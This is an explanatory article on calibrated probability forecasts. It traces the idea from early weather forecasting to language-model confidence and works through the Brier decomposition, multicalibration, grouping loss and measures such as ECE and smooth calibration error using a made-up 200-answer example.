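# Calibrated Confidence, and the Difference Between Not Knowing and Knowing That the Evidence Is Ambiguous

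## What does it mean for a stated probability to be calibrated?

A forecaster's probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the forecast events happen. A weather service that announces a 70% chance of rain on many days is calibrated at 70% if it rains on about 70% of those days. The same idea applies to a doctor who puts a probability on a diagnosis, to a spam filter, and to a language model that reports 90% confidence in its answer. The probability given in each case is called the *stated confidence*.

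Rain forecasts are the usual example, and interpreting one first requires knowing exactly what event it covers. *What does "Chance of Rain" really mean?* (Marsh, 2007) explains that in US National Weather Service forecasts, a 30% chance of showers means a 30% chance that at least 0.01 inch of rain will fall at a particular point during a stated period. It does not mean rain over 30% of the area or for 30% of the day. To explain the percentage itself, *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces an explanation that the UK Met Office used to give on its website. If your garden stays dry after an 80% forecast, the forecast was not wrong, but over a long run of days with that forecast, you should expect rain on about 80% of them.

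The mathematical definition says the same thing in one line. Let x be whatever the forecaster has to go on in a given case (pressure charts, a patient's record, the text of a question), let p(x) be the probability the forecaster then states, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, call a predictor perfectly calibrated if, for every value v that it ever states,

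$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid p(x) = v\,] = v.$$

The symbol E stands for an average, and the bar means "among the cases where". Since y is 0 or 1, its average is the share of cases in which the event happened. So the event should happen in 60% of the cases with a stated probability of 0.6. The condition has to hold at each v separately, so a good record at 60% doesn't make up for a bad one at 90%.

### One forecast is never enough

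No single forecast can be calibrated or miscalibrated. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the early experiments, explains that if you give a proposition a probability of .7 and it turns out false, your assessment is not invalidated, but if you give .7 to 10,000 independent propositions and only 25 turn out true, something is wrong with your assessments. The exceptions are forecasts of 0% and 100%. One wet day after a 0% forecast shows that the forecaster is not perfectly calibrated at 0%, however many dry days came before it, and one dry day does the same for a 100% forecast. But a dry day after a 0% forecast does not show that the forecaster is calibrated, since we would also expect a dry day after a 5% forecast.

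If calibration is a property of a collection of statements, we have to say which collection, and what counts as the event. The definition of the event can change whether the same forecasts are calibrated. Lichtenstein and her co-authors describe a year of rain forecasts from Hartford, Connecticut, where it was unclear whether the forecasters had meant to count a "trace" of precipitation, less than 0.01 inch, as precipitation. So the researchers checked the forecasts both ways. The 3,174 forecasts for six-hour periods were very well calibrated if traces counted, but the probabilities were too high if they did not. The 2,936 twelve-hour forecasts were very well calibrated if traces did not count, but the probabilities were too low if they did.

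*One Probability, Two Roles* (2026) concludes that the statement "the model is calibrated" is incomplete. Calibration is a joint property of the forecasts and the outcomes, so a claim of calibration has to name the set of cases checked and the conditions under which their frequencies should stay stable. A spam filter that was calibrated on last year's mail may be badly miscalibrated on this year's, even with no change to the filter, because spammers have changed what they send.

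### The probability of an event and confidence in an answer

So far the forecaster has given a probability for an event that someone else specified, such as rain tomorrow. Often, though, people and machines first choose an answer and then say how likely it is to be correct. Lichtenstein and her co-authors illustrate the difference with questions about absinthe. If you ask someone for the probability that "absinthe is a precious stone" is true, any number from 0 to 1 makes sense. You can also ask "What is absinthe?" and then ask for the probability that the answer is right. Or you can offer two options, a precious stone or a liqueur, and ask for the likelier one and the probability that it is correct. With two options, that probability should be at least .5, because anyone who thinks an option is less than 50% likely should have picked the other.

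Most recent machine learning work on calibration measures a system's confidence in its own answer. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines this kind of calibration by example. If a network makes 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, then 80 should be correct. Silva Filho and colleagues warn that this is a much weaker requirement than calibration of all the probabilities a system gives, and that later authors have not always noticed the difference.

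Confidence in an answer can be calibrated even when the probabilities behind it are not. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on 100 days, and it rains on all of them. On another 100 days the forecaster gives a 20% chance, and it rains on 40. The stated probabilities are too low by 20 points in both groups. But each forecast can also be treated as an answer, "rain" or "no rain", held with 80% confidence. The "rain" answers are right 100 times and the "no rain" answers 60 times, which is 160 out of 200, or 80%. The confidence is therefore calibrated, although someone using the forecasts to decide whether to water the garden would be given too low a chance of rain every day. For yes-or-no events, if the probabilities are calibrated, then the confidence in the likelier answer always is too.

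### Overconfidence and underconfidence

Someone who says each of their answers has a .8 probability of being right is *overconfident* if 70% of those answers are right and *underconfident* if 95% are.

A forecast of 5% can be as bold as one of 95%, so overconfidence in event probabilities means that they are too close to 0 or 1, and underconfidence means that they are too close to the middle. The weather studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues review include a set of 4,138 precipitation forecasts that were overconfident in this sense, with low probabilities that were too low and high ones that were too high. Eight forecasters in Salt Lake City, whose 1,095 predictions were checked in 1951, instead gave rain too high a probability across most of the scale. This is better described as a bias towards rain than as overconfidence. The reviewers suggest that it arose because people complain less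 about carrying an umbrella unnecessarily than about being caught in the rain without one.

From here on, we will use a made-up data set in which a system answers 200 questions and gives each answer one of two confidence levels.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 80 | 80% | overconfident by 10 points |
| 60% | 100 | 65 | 65% | underconfident by 5 points |

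Overall the system is right 145 times, or 72.5% of the time, against an average stated confidence of 75%. The gap is only 2.5 points because the errors partly cancel, so someone who compared only the averages might well be satisfied. Chance could also explain some of the error. A perfectly calibrated system would get 65 or more right out of 100 answers at 60% nearly one time in five, so that row alone is weak evidence of miscalibration. It would get 80 or fewer right out of 100 at 90% only about once in 500 tries. For illustration, we can ignore chance and treat the shares in the table as long-run frequencies.

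### From weather forecasts to language models

Forecasters were checking tables like this one more than a century ago. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, proposed that each weather prediction carry a number showing how certain the forecaster was, and he reported on 1,951 of his own predictions. Those he marked "almost certain" came true 98.5% of the time, and those he marked "doubtful" came true 78.7% of the time. Historians long treated Cooke as the first to deal explicitly with uncertainty in forecasts, but Murphy (1998), in *The early history of probability forecasts*, reports that earlier discussions have since been found. In 1920 Cleve Hallenbeck published a table of 123 rain forecasts, grouped into bands of ten percentage points, with the share of wet days for each band. Rain followed 8 of his 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%.

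In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worried that forecasters were "playing the system", that is, forecasting whatever would look good under the verification rules instead of what they thought would happen. He proposed a score that penalizes forecasts based on the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. He also compared forecast and observed frequencies for 85 rain forecasts and concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale. But he warned that a good match between the two does not by itself show how useful the forecasts are.

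Meteorology had a volume of forecasts that other fields lacked. According to *Probability forecasting in meteorology*, the US weather service began issuing public rain probabilities nationwide in 1965, which gave researchers very large sets of forecasts to check. In figures for April 1967 to March 1968, which Lichtenstein and her co-authors reproduce, the forecasts for the nearest period differed from the observed frequencies by an average of only 3 percentage points.

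Psychologists had meanwhile come to the same property by asking people how sure they were of a word glimpsed on a screen or of a fact about the world. One of their names for it was "realism of confidence". Meteorologists often called it "reliability", and some still do. By 1976, reviewers had reported that most people other than weather forecasters were poorly calibrated, and mostly overconfident.

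Statisticians usually quote the definition in Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), under which a forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, 30% of the events to which he gives a probability of 30% happen. Dawid also proved that a forecaster whose probabilities obey the rules of probability theory must expect to be well calibrated, a result he found troubling.

Machine learning researchers took up the idea in earnest later. In 2005, Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana found that the neural networks of the time typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on yes-or-no tasks. In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared an older image classifier of 5 layers with a newer one of 110 layers and found that the newer network was more accurate but far too confident. Researchers can now ask a language model directly how confident it is. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant,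 Huang and colleagues asked 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

### The true conditional probability

In explaining an 80% forecast, the Met Office refers both to the long run of days with an 80% forecast and to rain "on about 80% of days when the weather conditions are like tomorrow's". These are different groups of days, and calibration concerns the first, days with the same *forecast*. The frequency of rain among days with the same *conditions* is the *true conditional probability*, or more generally, the frequency of the outcome among all cases that share the same available input x. Gopalan and Hu write it as p\*(x) = E[y | x].

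The probability a calibrated forecaster states depends on the available input. Suppose it rains on 60% of days with falling pressure and on 30% of days in September. On a September day with falling pressure, a forecaster who has only a barometer will say 60%, and one who has only a calendar will say 30%. Both can be calibrated, because each number is an average over a different set of days. A third forecaster, who has both instruments, might find that it rains on 50% of September days with falling pressure, and would be right to say 50%. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes Hans Reichenbach's 1949 statement of it, that one event belongs to many classes and that different probabilities result, but denies that this is really a problem.

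Dawid was sceptical of any talk of the "true" probability of rain on a given day. He doubted that one could pick out the days identical to it in all relevant respects, or that two forecasters would agree on which days those were. This is a fair objection to a probability that belongs to the day itself, but it has less force here, where the "true" probability is true only relative to a stated input. Even so, a rich input, such as a full medical record, may never occur twice, and then nobody can observe the frequency directly. As Gopalan and Hu point out, we see only the outcomes, not the values of p\*.

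Calibration is a weaker requirement than matching the true probability of each case, which is why we can check it. As *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) explains, the definition groups all cases that receive the same prediction, even if their true probabilities differ, and requires only that the group's average match the prediction. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain on each of 100 days, and it rains on 50 of them. The true conditional probability may have been 50% every day. Or the forecaster's charts, properly read, might have shown that rain was certain on 50 of the days and impossible on the other 50, but the forecaster could not tell which were which. The record of forecasts and outcomes would look the same in both cases.

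Suppose one person predicts a hundred tosses of a coin that she has tested and knows to be fair. Another says which of two rivers is longer, for a hundred pairs of rivers he has never heard of. Both state 50% confidence every time, and each is right about 50 times, so both are calibrated. His 50% comes from ignorance, and an atlas would bring his confidence close to 100%. No book would help her, because she already understands the evidence fully and it still points both ways. If we have only their stated probabilities, how could we tell the difference, and when would it matter?

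## What does calibration guarantee to someone who acts on the number, and what does it leave out?

If you can see only the stated probability and have to act on it, a calibrated 50% from the man guessing about rivers is just as useful as a calibrated 50% from the woman tossing a coin. Bets on either would win half the time. The same holds for decisions where the possible gain and loss are far from equal.

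### When to carry an umbrella

Gopalan and Hu show why with the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one on a dry day gives you a loss of 0.1, standing in the rain without one gives you a loss of 0.9, and the other two combinations give you no loss. If you knew the true conditional probability of rain, q, your expected loss would be 0.1 × (1 − q) with the umbrella and 0.9 × q without it. These are equal at q = 0.1, so carrying the umbrella is the best choice whenever the chance of rain is 10% or more.

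Now suppose you don't know q and have only a forecast. The true conditional probability may vary among the days on which the forecaster states 20%, but you can't tell those days apart, so you need one policy for all of them. If the forecaster is calibrated, it rains on 20% of them. Your average daily loss is then 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 if you carry the umbrella and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 if you leave it at home. These averages would be the same if the true probability were 20% on every one of those days, so the 10% threshold is still the best one. The same argument works for other stated probabilities and other losses. Someone deciding whether to hold a party indoors has a different threshold, but can use the same forecast in the same way.

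*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) divides this guarantee into "no surprises" and "no regrets". No surprises means that the average loss you calculate from the forecasts equals the average loss you suffer. No regrets means that no other rule based only on the forecasts would have done better. Without calibration, both can fail. If it rains on 20% of the days with a 5% forecast, you leave the umbrella at home expecting to lose 0.045 a day, but you lose 0.18. You would have lost only 0.08 by carrying it. The converse, which goes back to Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra in 1998, is that if a forecaster is miscalibrated, some possible user, with some set of losses, would do better by adjusting the stated probabilities before acting on them.

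Miscalibration that harms one user may not harm you. Suppose you carry an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 10%. If it rains on only 20% of the days with a 50% forecast, you still make the right choice by carrying it. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) prove in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* that miscalibration worsens a yes-or-no decision only when the stated probability and the observed frequency fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The added loss is then proportional to the distance between the observed frequency and the threshold. If it rains on 20% of the days with a 5% forecast, that distance is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, and you lose 0.18 on average by leaving the umbrella at home instead of 0.08 by carrying it.

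Calibration's guarantee applies only to someone who uses the forecast alone. If you can also see black clouds, calibration does not rule out rain on half of the days that have both black clouds and a 5% forecast. The guarantee is also about averages. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) proves that acting on a calibrated forecast is optimal among rules that depend only on the forecast, but notes that it need not be optimal in each case. Someone who cares more about avoiding a bad outcome than about the average may want something else from a forecaster, such as a set of outcomes that contains the true one with high probability.

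You can have "no surprises" and still do worse than you would have done with the true conditional probabilities. Suppose that of 100 days with a 20% forecast, rain was certain on 20 and impossible on 80. You carry the umbrella on all 100 days and lose 8 in total, exactly as you expected. Someone who read the same charts better would have known which days were which and lost nothing.

### The forecaster who always states the base rate

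The overall frequency of an event is called its *base rate*. If it rains on 20 days out of every 100, a forecaster can announce 20% every morning without looking at a chart, and she will be perfectly calibrated. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) points out that calibrated forecasts are easy to produce if they don't have to be informative. If you act on her forecasts, you carry the umbrella every day and lose 8 per 100 days, compared with 18 if you never carry it. But you learn nothing new from her forecasts after the first one.

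Her rival is also calibrated. He states 4% on 50 of the days, of which 2 are wet, and 36% on the other 50, of which 18 are wet. You leave the umbrella at home on the 4% days, get wet twice, and lose 1.8. On the 36% days you carry it, needlessly on 32 of them, and lose 3.2. Your total loss is 5, compared with 8 when you use her forecasts. You lose less with his because they have more *resolution* than hers, which have none. Resolution is how far a forecaster's probabilities separate cases that turn out differently.

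### Splitting the Brier score

Brier's score depends on both calibration and resolution. As now usually defined for yes-or-no events, it is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and someone who always states 50% scores 0.25. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster's expected score is lowest when she reports what she believes.

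In the 200-answer data set, each right answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the total and each wrong one adds 0.81, so the 80 right and 20 wrong answers add 17. At 60% confidence, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one 0.36, so the 65 right and 35 wrong answers add 23. The score is 40/200 = 0.20.

It is hard to say whether 0.20 is good. In 1973 Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into more informative parts:

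$$\text{Brier score} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(v_k - \bar{y}_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar{y}_k - \bar{y})^2 \;+\; \bar{y}(1-\bar{y}).$$

Here $v_k$ is one of the stated probabilities, $n_k$ is how many of the N cases received it, $\bar{y}_k$ is the share of those cases in which the event happened, and $\bar{y}$ is the base rate. For the 200 answers, the event is a right answer, and the base rate is 72.5%.

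| Part | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | ½ × 0.10² + ½ × 0.05² | 0.00625 |
| Resolution (subtracted) | ½ × (0.80 − 0.725)² + ½ × (0.65 − 0.725)² | 0.005625 |
| Base-rate uncertainty | 0.725 × 0.275 | 0.199375 |
| Brier score | 0.00625 − 0.005625 + 0.199375 | 0.20 |

Nearly all of the Brier score is base-rate uncertainty, which depends on how often the system is right, not on how it assigns confidence. So when two systems differ in accuracy, the one with the lower score may not be the one whose confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

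*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gets the same parts more easily, by comparing scores. Correcting the system's confidence levels to 80% and 65% would lower its score by 0.00625, to 0.19375. That reduction is the miscalibration. Stating 72.5% for every answer would score 0.199375, which is worse than the corrected system by 0.005625, the resolution. It would still score slightly better than the uncorrected system, which loses more through miscalibration than it gains by distinguishing its better answers from its worse ones.

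Miscalibration is easier to fix than poor resolution. According to Zhu and Ebert, statistical correction can always restore calibration in principle, but it cannot improve resolution. With a long enough record of forecasts and outcomes, anyone could replace 90% with 80% and 60% with 65% without understanding any of the questions. Improving resolution requires finding something that distinguishes the right answers from the wrong ones. Foster and Hart argue in *Calibeating* that tests of expertise should use the Brier score and not calibration alone, because a forecaster's expertise lies in how well he sorts the cases.

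### Errors that cancel

Suppose someone makes the correction, so the system now states 80% and 65% and is perfectly calibrated on these 200 answers. But the questions come from two subjects.

| Stated confidence | Subject | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | History | 50 | 48 | 96% |
| 80% | Chemistry | 50 | 32 | 64% |
| 65% | History | 60 | 39 | 65% |
| 65% | Chemistry | 40 | 26 | 65% |

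At 80% confidence, the system is underconfident by 16 points in history and overconfident by 16 points in chemistry, so the errors cancel. If a chemistry student wants to check every answer that is less than 70% likely to be right, and relies on the stated confidence to decide which ones to check, he will accept 50 answers that he should have checked, 18 of which are wrong.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a stronger requirement called *multicalibration*. You first choose a collection of groups, which may overlap. A predictor is multicalibrated if, for every group S in the collection and every stated probability v,

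$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid p(x) = v,\; x \in S\,] = v,$$

at least approximately. Their motive was fairness. They describe a lender whose algorithm gives every member of a disadvantaged community the same low probability of repaying a loan, equal to the community's average. The probabilities are calibrated for the community, but the lender turns away members who would have repaid. The algorithm is acting as a base-rate forecaster for that community. If the lender's data can identify the qualified members, then putting them on the list as a group of their own rules this out.

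A simple way to achieve multicalibration is to correct one error at a time. You look for a group and a stated probability where the observed frequency is too far off, change the prediction for those cases to the observed frequency, and repeat. In the table, this would change 80% to 96% for history and to 64% for chemistry, and the Brier score would fall from 0.19375 to 0.18095. When groups overlap, correcting one can spoil the calibration of another. But each correction lowers the Brier score by at least some minimum amount, and the score can't go below zero, so the process must end. Because every correction improves the score, multicalibration sacrifices essentially no accuracy, unlike many fairness requirements.

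If the collection of groups is rich enough, multicalibration also rules out some uninformative forecasts. The forecaster who says 20% every day fails if the groups include the winter months and winter is wetter than the rest of the year. Gopalan and Hu describe a more general result, in which a single multicalibrated predictor can perform about as well as the best predictor in a benchmark class on a large family of loss functions, not only the one used in training.

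If calibration were required on every possible group, including each single case, only the true conditional probabilities would pass, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that nobody can learn those from a small sample. Some groups also can't be identified in time. In their example, a city gets an 80% forecast of rain for each of ten winter days, and it rains on eight of them. The mayor complains that the forecaster was far too pessimistic about the two sunny days, but nothing in the data beforehand distinguished those days from the rest. The paper's definition therefore covers only groups that a limited computation could pick out from the available data, such as people who share some combination of four attributes.

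Lengthening the list of groups adds relatively little to the number of examples needed. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) cites a bound on how many examples are enough for a finite list, which grows with the cube of the precision but only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Ignoring smaller factors, the bound increases about eightfold when the permitted error is halved, but only about doubles when the number of groups rises from a thousand to a million.

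Knowing which groups to put on the list is harder. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, studied a predictor that estimates whether answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, are right. They had already multicalibrated it by topic. On computer-security questions where it gave a probability between 70% and 80%, the average probability was 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were right, so it looked well calibrated. They then split the answers by the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Where the model had considered several plausible answers, it was right only 50.0% of the time, against 90.6% for the rest, yet the predictor's average probability was about 76% for both groups. This example was chosen to make the point and covers fewer than 100 answers, but the same kind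 of error appeared more widely. On four sets of questions, adding groups based on the chain of thought lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with using topics alone. On three of the four, chain-of-thought groups alone did better than topics alone.

Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, argue that industry has been slow to adopt multicalibration partly because practitioners struggle to specify the groups. Their method, which Meta uses on hundreds of models, needs only a list of features, such as a user's age and country. It then fits decision trees to find the combinations of features where the predictions are off. In live comparisons, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling, a standard correction that fits one curve to all cases, on 24 of 27 models. People don't have to think of every group, but they still have to choose the features, and no method of this kind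 can correct for a difference that none of the features reflects. The corrections also depend on the data used to fit them. Fedorova and colleagues warn that a predictor corrected on trivia questions may do badly on political ones.

### Variation hidden inside one stated probability

However long the list, cases with the same stated probability may still differ in ways that no listed group captures. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, study this hidden variation through a quantity called the *grouping loss*. For the Brier score, it is the variance of the true conditional probability among cases with the same stated probability, averaged over all the stated probabilities. Writing c for the observed frequency among cases with the stated probability p, the expected Brier score is

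$$\mathbb{E}[(p-y)^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(p-c)^2]}_{\text{miscalibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(p^*-c)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[p^*(1-p^*)]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}.$$

The irreducible loss would remain even if the forecaster always stated the true conditional probability. In terms of Murphy's formula, the grouping loss and the irreducible loss together equal the base-rate uncertainty minus the resolution. The grouping loss is therefore the additional resolution the forecaster could have achieved with the available input.

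For the corrected 200-answer system, grouping loss and irreducible loss add up to 0.19375. The split by subject shows that at least 0.0128 of this is grouping loss, which is more than twice the system's resolution. The other 0.18095 may be irreducible, or an untried division of the questions might show that some of it is grouping loss too.

Since nobody can observe the true conditional probabilities, Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss in much the same way. They take cases with similar stated probabilities, use a decision tree to divide them into regions, and compare how often the event happens in each region. They use half the data to find the regions and the other half to measure the frequencies, because otherwise the tree would pick up chance differences. They tested 15 image classifiers on pictures of familiar objects in unfamiliar forms, such as paintings,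 tattoos and origami, and found substantial grouping loss in most of them. Recalibrating the classifiers did not remove it. They found little or none on ordinary photographs like those in the training data. Similarly, a language model that sorted questions by topic showed grouping loss on five topics it had not been trained on, but no evidence of it on five topics it had. A lower bound near zero does not rule out grouping loss, however, since the tree may have missed the relevant division.

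Whether the hidden variation matters to you depends on your threshold. Suppose that half of the days with a 10% forecast have a true probability of 0% and the other half 20%. With only the forecast, you lose an average of 0.09 a day whether you carry the umbrella or not. If you could tell the days apart, you would carry it only on the 20% days and lose an average of 0.04. A 50% forecast that hides equal numbers of 40% and 60% days has the same grouping loss, but you would carry the umbrella on both kinds of day anyway, so telling them apart wouldn't help. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that grouping loss always makes decisions worse when the calibrated probability is exactly at the threshold, and that the most harm it can do shrinks as the probability moves away from the threshold.

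They also tested how far recalibration can improve decisions, using six pretrained models that detect hate speech, 14 data sets and a range of thresholds. The simplest recalibration method, isotonic regression, improved decisions more than the elaborate ones, which suggests that further work on recalibration would add little. Retraining the model's last layer on the new data helped more. Their estimate of how much grouping loss harmed decisions accounted for about half of the variation in how much this retraining added, while the usual measures of calibration error, along with the Brier score, accounted for at most a tenth. A form of multicalibration that they designed to reduce grouping loss needed less computation than retraining but improved decisions less.

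## How is miscalibration measured?

The usual starting point is a *reliability diagram*, which plots the observed frequency (vertical axis) against each stated probability (horizontal axis). If the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. In the 200-answer data set, the point for 90% confidence is at 80%, below the diagonal, and the point for 60% is at 65%, slightly above it. The diagram shows where on the scale the errors are and in which direction. But a point based on three answers looks the same as one based on three thousand, so a good diagram also shows the number of cases behind each point.

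Most systems use more than two levels of confidence. A neural network may never give the same probability twice, which leaves only one prediction at each probability, too few to measure a frequency. The usual solution is to group similar probabilities into *bins*, such as 80% to 90%, and plot each bin's average stated probability against its observed frequency.

### Expected calibration error

The *expected calibration error*, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. You take the gap between stated probability and observed frequency in each bin, ignore its sign, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

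$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,|v_k - \bar{y}_k|.$$

The symbols are the same as in Murphy's formula, except that $v_k$ is now the average stated probability in bin k. In the 200-answer data set, the gaps are 0.10 at 90% confidence and 0.05 at 60%, and each level has half the answers. So the ECE is ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0.05 = 0.075. This is three times the 0.025 gap between average confidence and overall accuracy, because the two errors no longer cancel.

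*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, describes ECE as the measure that scientific publications usually report. It suggests also checking the *maximum calibration error*, the largest gap in any bin (here 0.10), when a large error would be dangerous. ECE is an average, so it can stay low despite such a gap. If a diagnostic system is off by 40 points for 2% of its patients, those patients add only 0.008 to its ECE.

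### What bins hide and what they add

If all 200 answers go into one bin that runs from 50% to 100%, the errors partly cancel again and the ECE falls to 0.025. Merging bins never raises the ECE, and it lowers the ECE whenever the merged bins have errors in opposite directions.

Narrow bins avoid this but hold fewer cases, so chance produces larger gaps within each bin. Because ECE ignores the sign of each gap, these add up instead of canceling out. A perfectly calibrated system that gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 100 at 60% will still have an ECE of about 0.03 on average. If its confidence varied by tenths of a percentage point around those two levels, and each bin held only ten answers, the average would be about 0.095, which is higher than the miscalibrated system's 0.075. So an ECE means little until you know what a perfectly calibrated system would score with the same number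 of cases and the same bins. You can find out by simulating outcomes from the stated probabilities many times and computing the ECE each time.

Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, describe the extreme case, where every forecast is different and gets its own bin. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, and a forecaster reports each of them exactly. The observed frequency in each bin is either 0 or 1, so it differs from the forecast by at least 1/3, and the ECE is about 0.48 however many cases you collect. A forecaster who always says 50% has only one bin, and after 1,000 cases the ECE will be about 0.01. Because the perfect forecaster scores far worse than the uninformative one, the measure gives forecasters an incentive to misreport their probabilities.

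One proposed replacement is the *averaged two-bin calibration error*. You split the probability scale in two, add up the differences between forecasts and outcomes on each side, and square the two totals, then average the results over all possible split points. Chance then adds the same amount to the expected score whatever the forecaster reports, so reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected score in a sample of any size.

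Others have kept ECE and tried to choose the bins better. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that, in a version of ECE that squares the gaps, the bias from small samples fades if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of cases. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, balance the two kinds of error by letting the number of bins grow with the cube root of the number of cases, so 1,000 cases get roughly ten bins and a million get roughly a hundred. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECESweep, which takes the largest number of bins at which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next.

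*V-ECE* (2026) estimates calibration error without bins by fitting a function that predicts the observed frequency from the stated probability. For ordinary ECE, this function only has to show whether the system is overconfident or underconfident at each probability. Once we know the system is overconfident around 90%, for example, the average difference between its confidence and the outcomes there gives the size of the error.

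### When a tiny change makes a large difference

Even with unlimited data and no bins, a tiny change in forecasts can cause a large change in ECE, as Gopalan and Hu show with a simple example. Suppose that half of all days are wet, and a forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every day. Her ECE is 0. If she instead says 50.1% on every wet day and 49.9% on every dry one, her ECE rises to 0.499, because it rains on all of the days with a 50.1% forecast and none of the days with a 49.9% forecast.

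The ECE depends on an arbitrary choice of how many bins to use. With eleven equal-width bins, both forecasts fall in the middle bin and the ECE is 0. With ten, a boundary at 50% separates them and the ECE is 0.499.

In a sense, the new forecasts are badly miscalibrated, as their ECE indicates, even though nobody who acts on them does worse than before. They now contain perfect information about the weather, and someone who takes them at face value makes little use of it. But a difference of a tenth of a point is often just rounding, and a developer who finds a large ECE can't tell whether the model needs serious work or only an adjustment too small to notice.

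### Smooth calibration error and distance to calibration

We can also write ECE as the highest score a critic can get when trying to show that the forecasts are biased, which makes the repair easier to see. For each stated probability p, the critic picks a weight w(p) between −1 and 1, and the score is the average of w(p) × (y − p). The best choice is 1 wherever the event happens more often than stated and −1 wherever it happens less often.

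To get the *smooth calibration error*, which Sham Kakade and Dean Foster introduced in 2008, you forbid the critic to change his weights abruptly. The weights for two stated probabilities may differ by no more than the probabilities do:

$$\text{smCE} = \max_{w}\ \mathbb{E}[\,w(p)(y-p)\,], \qquad |w(p)-w(p')| \le |p-p'|.$$

In the rain example, the weights for 49.9% and 50.1% can differ by only 0.002, so the smooth calibration error is about 0.0005. For the 200 answers, the critic's best choice is −1 at 90% confidence and −0.7 at 60%, which gives an error of 0.0325. A positive weight at 60%, where the system is underconfident, would give a higher total, but the two levels are too close together to allow one alongside −1 at 90%.

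The smooth calibration error is stable, since it can change by at most twice the average change in the forecasts. It is also practical to measure. According to *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026), the number of cases needed to estimate it grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving that error takes about four times as many cases.

The *distance to calibration*, a more direct measure, is the smallest average change in the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. In the rain example it is 0.001, because moving every forecast back to 50% is enough.

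Changing the confidence levels of the 200 answers to 80% and 65% calibrates them with an average change of 0.075, the same as the ECE. But a smaller change might be enough. Suppose that something in the questions could have flagged 10 of the 20 wrong answers at 90% confidence. Moving those ten to the lower level leaves 80 right out of 90 at the top and 65 right out of 110 below. Adjusting the levels to about 89% and 59% then calibrates the answers, for an overall average change of 0.025. Whether this is possible depends on information in the questions that isn't in the record of forecasts and outcomes. From the record alone, we can only say that the distance to the nearest calibrated system is between 0.025 and 0.075. Gopalan and Hu explain that the smooth calibration error is always within a factor of two of the lower end of this range, and that no measure based only on the record can do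 fundamentally better.

A low smooth calibration error does not guarantee good decisions. Suppose the forecaster reverses her nudges and says 50.1% on dry days and 49.9% on wet ones. The smooth calibration error is still about 0.0005, but someone who prepares for rain whenever the forecast is above 50% will be wrong every day, and would be right every day by doing the opposite. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows that such cases exist however small the smooth calibration error is, and extends an earlier remedy, adding random noise to the forecasts before acting on them. With noise of up to ten percentage points either way, this user would be wrong on only about half of the days, as expected with a calibrated forecast of 50%. The right amount of noise depends on the smooth calibration error, and the bound on the extra loss shrinks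 only with the square root of that error.

### The most that miscalibration could cost

In 2024, Lunjia Hu and Yifan Wu proposed measuring miscalibration by its effect on decisions. In any task with payoffs between 0 and 1, a user who trusts the forecasts may earn less than she could have under the best rule based on the same forecasts. The *calibration decision loss*, or CDL, is the largest such shortfall across all these tasks.

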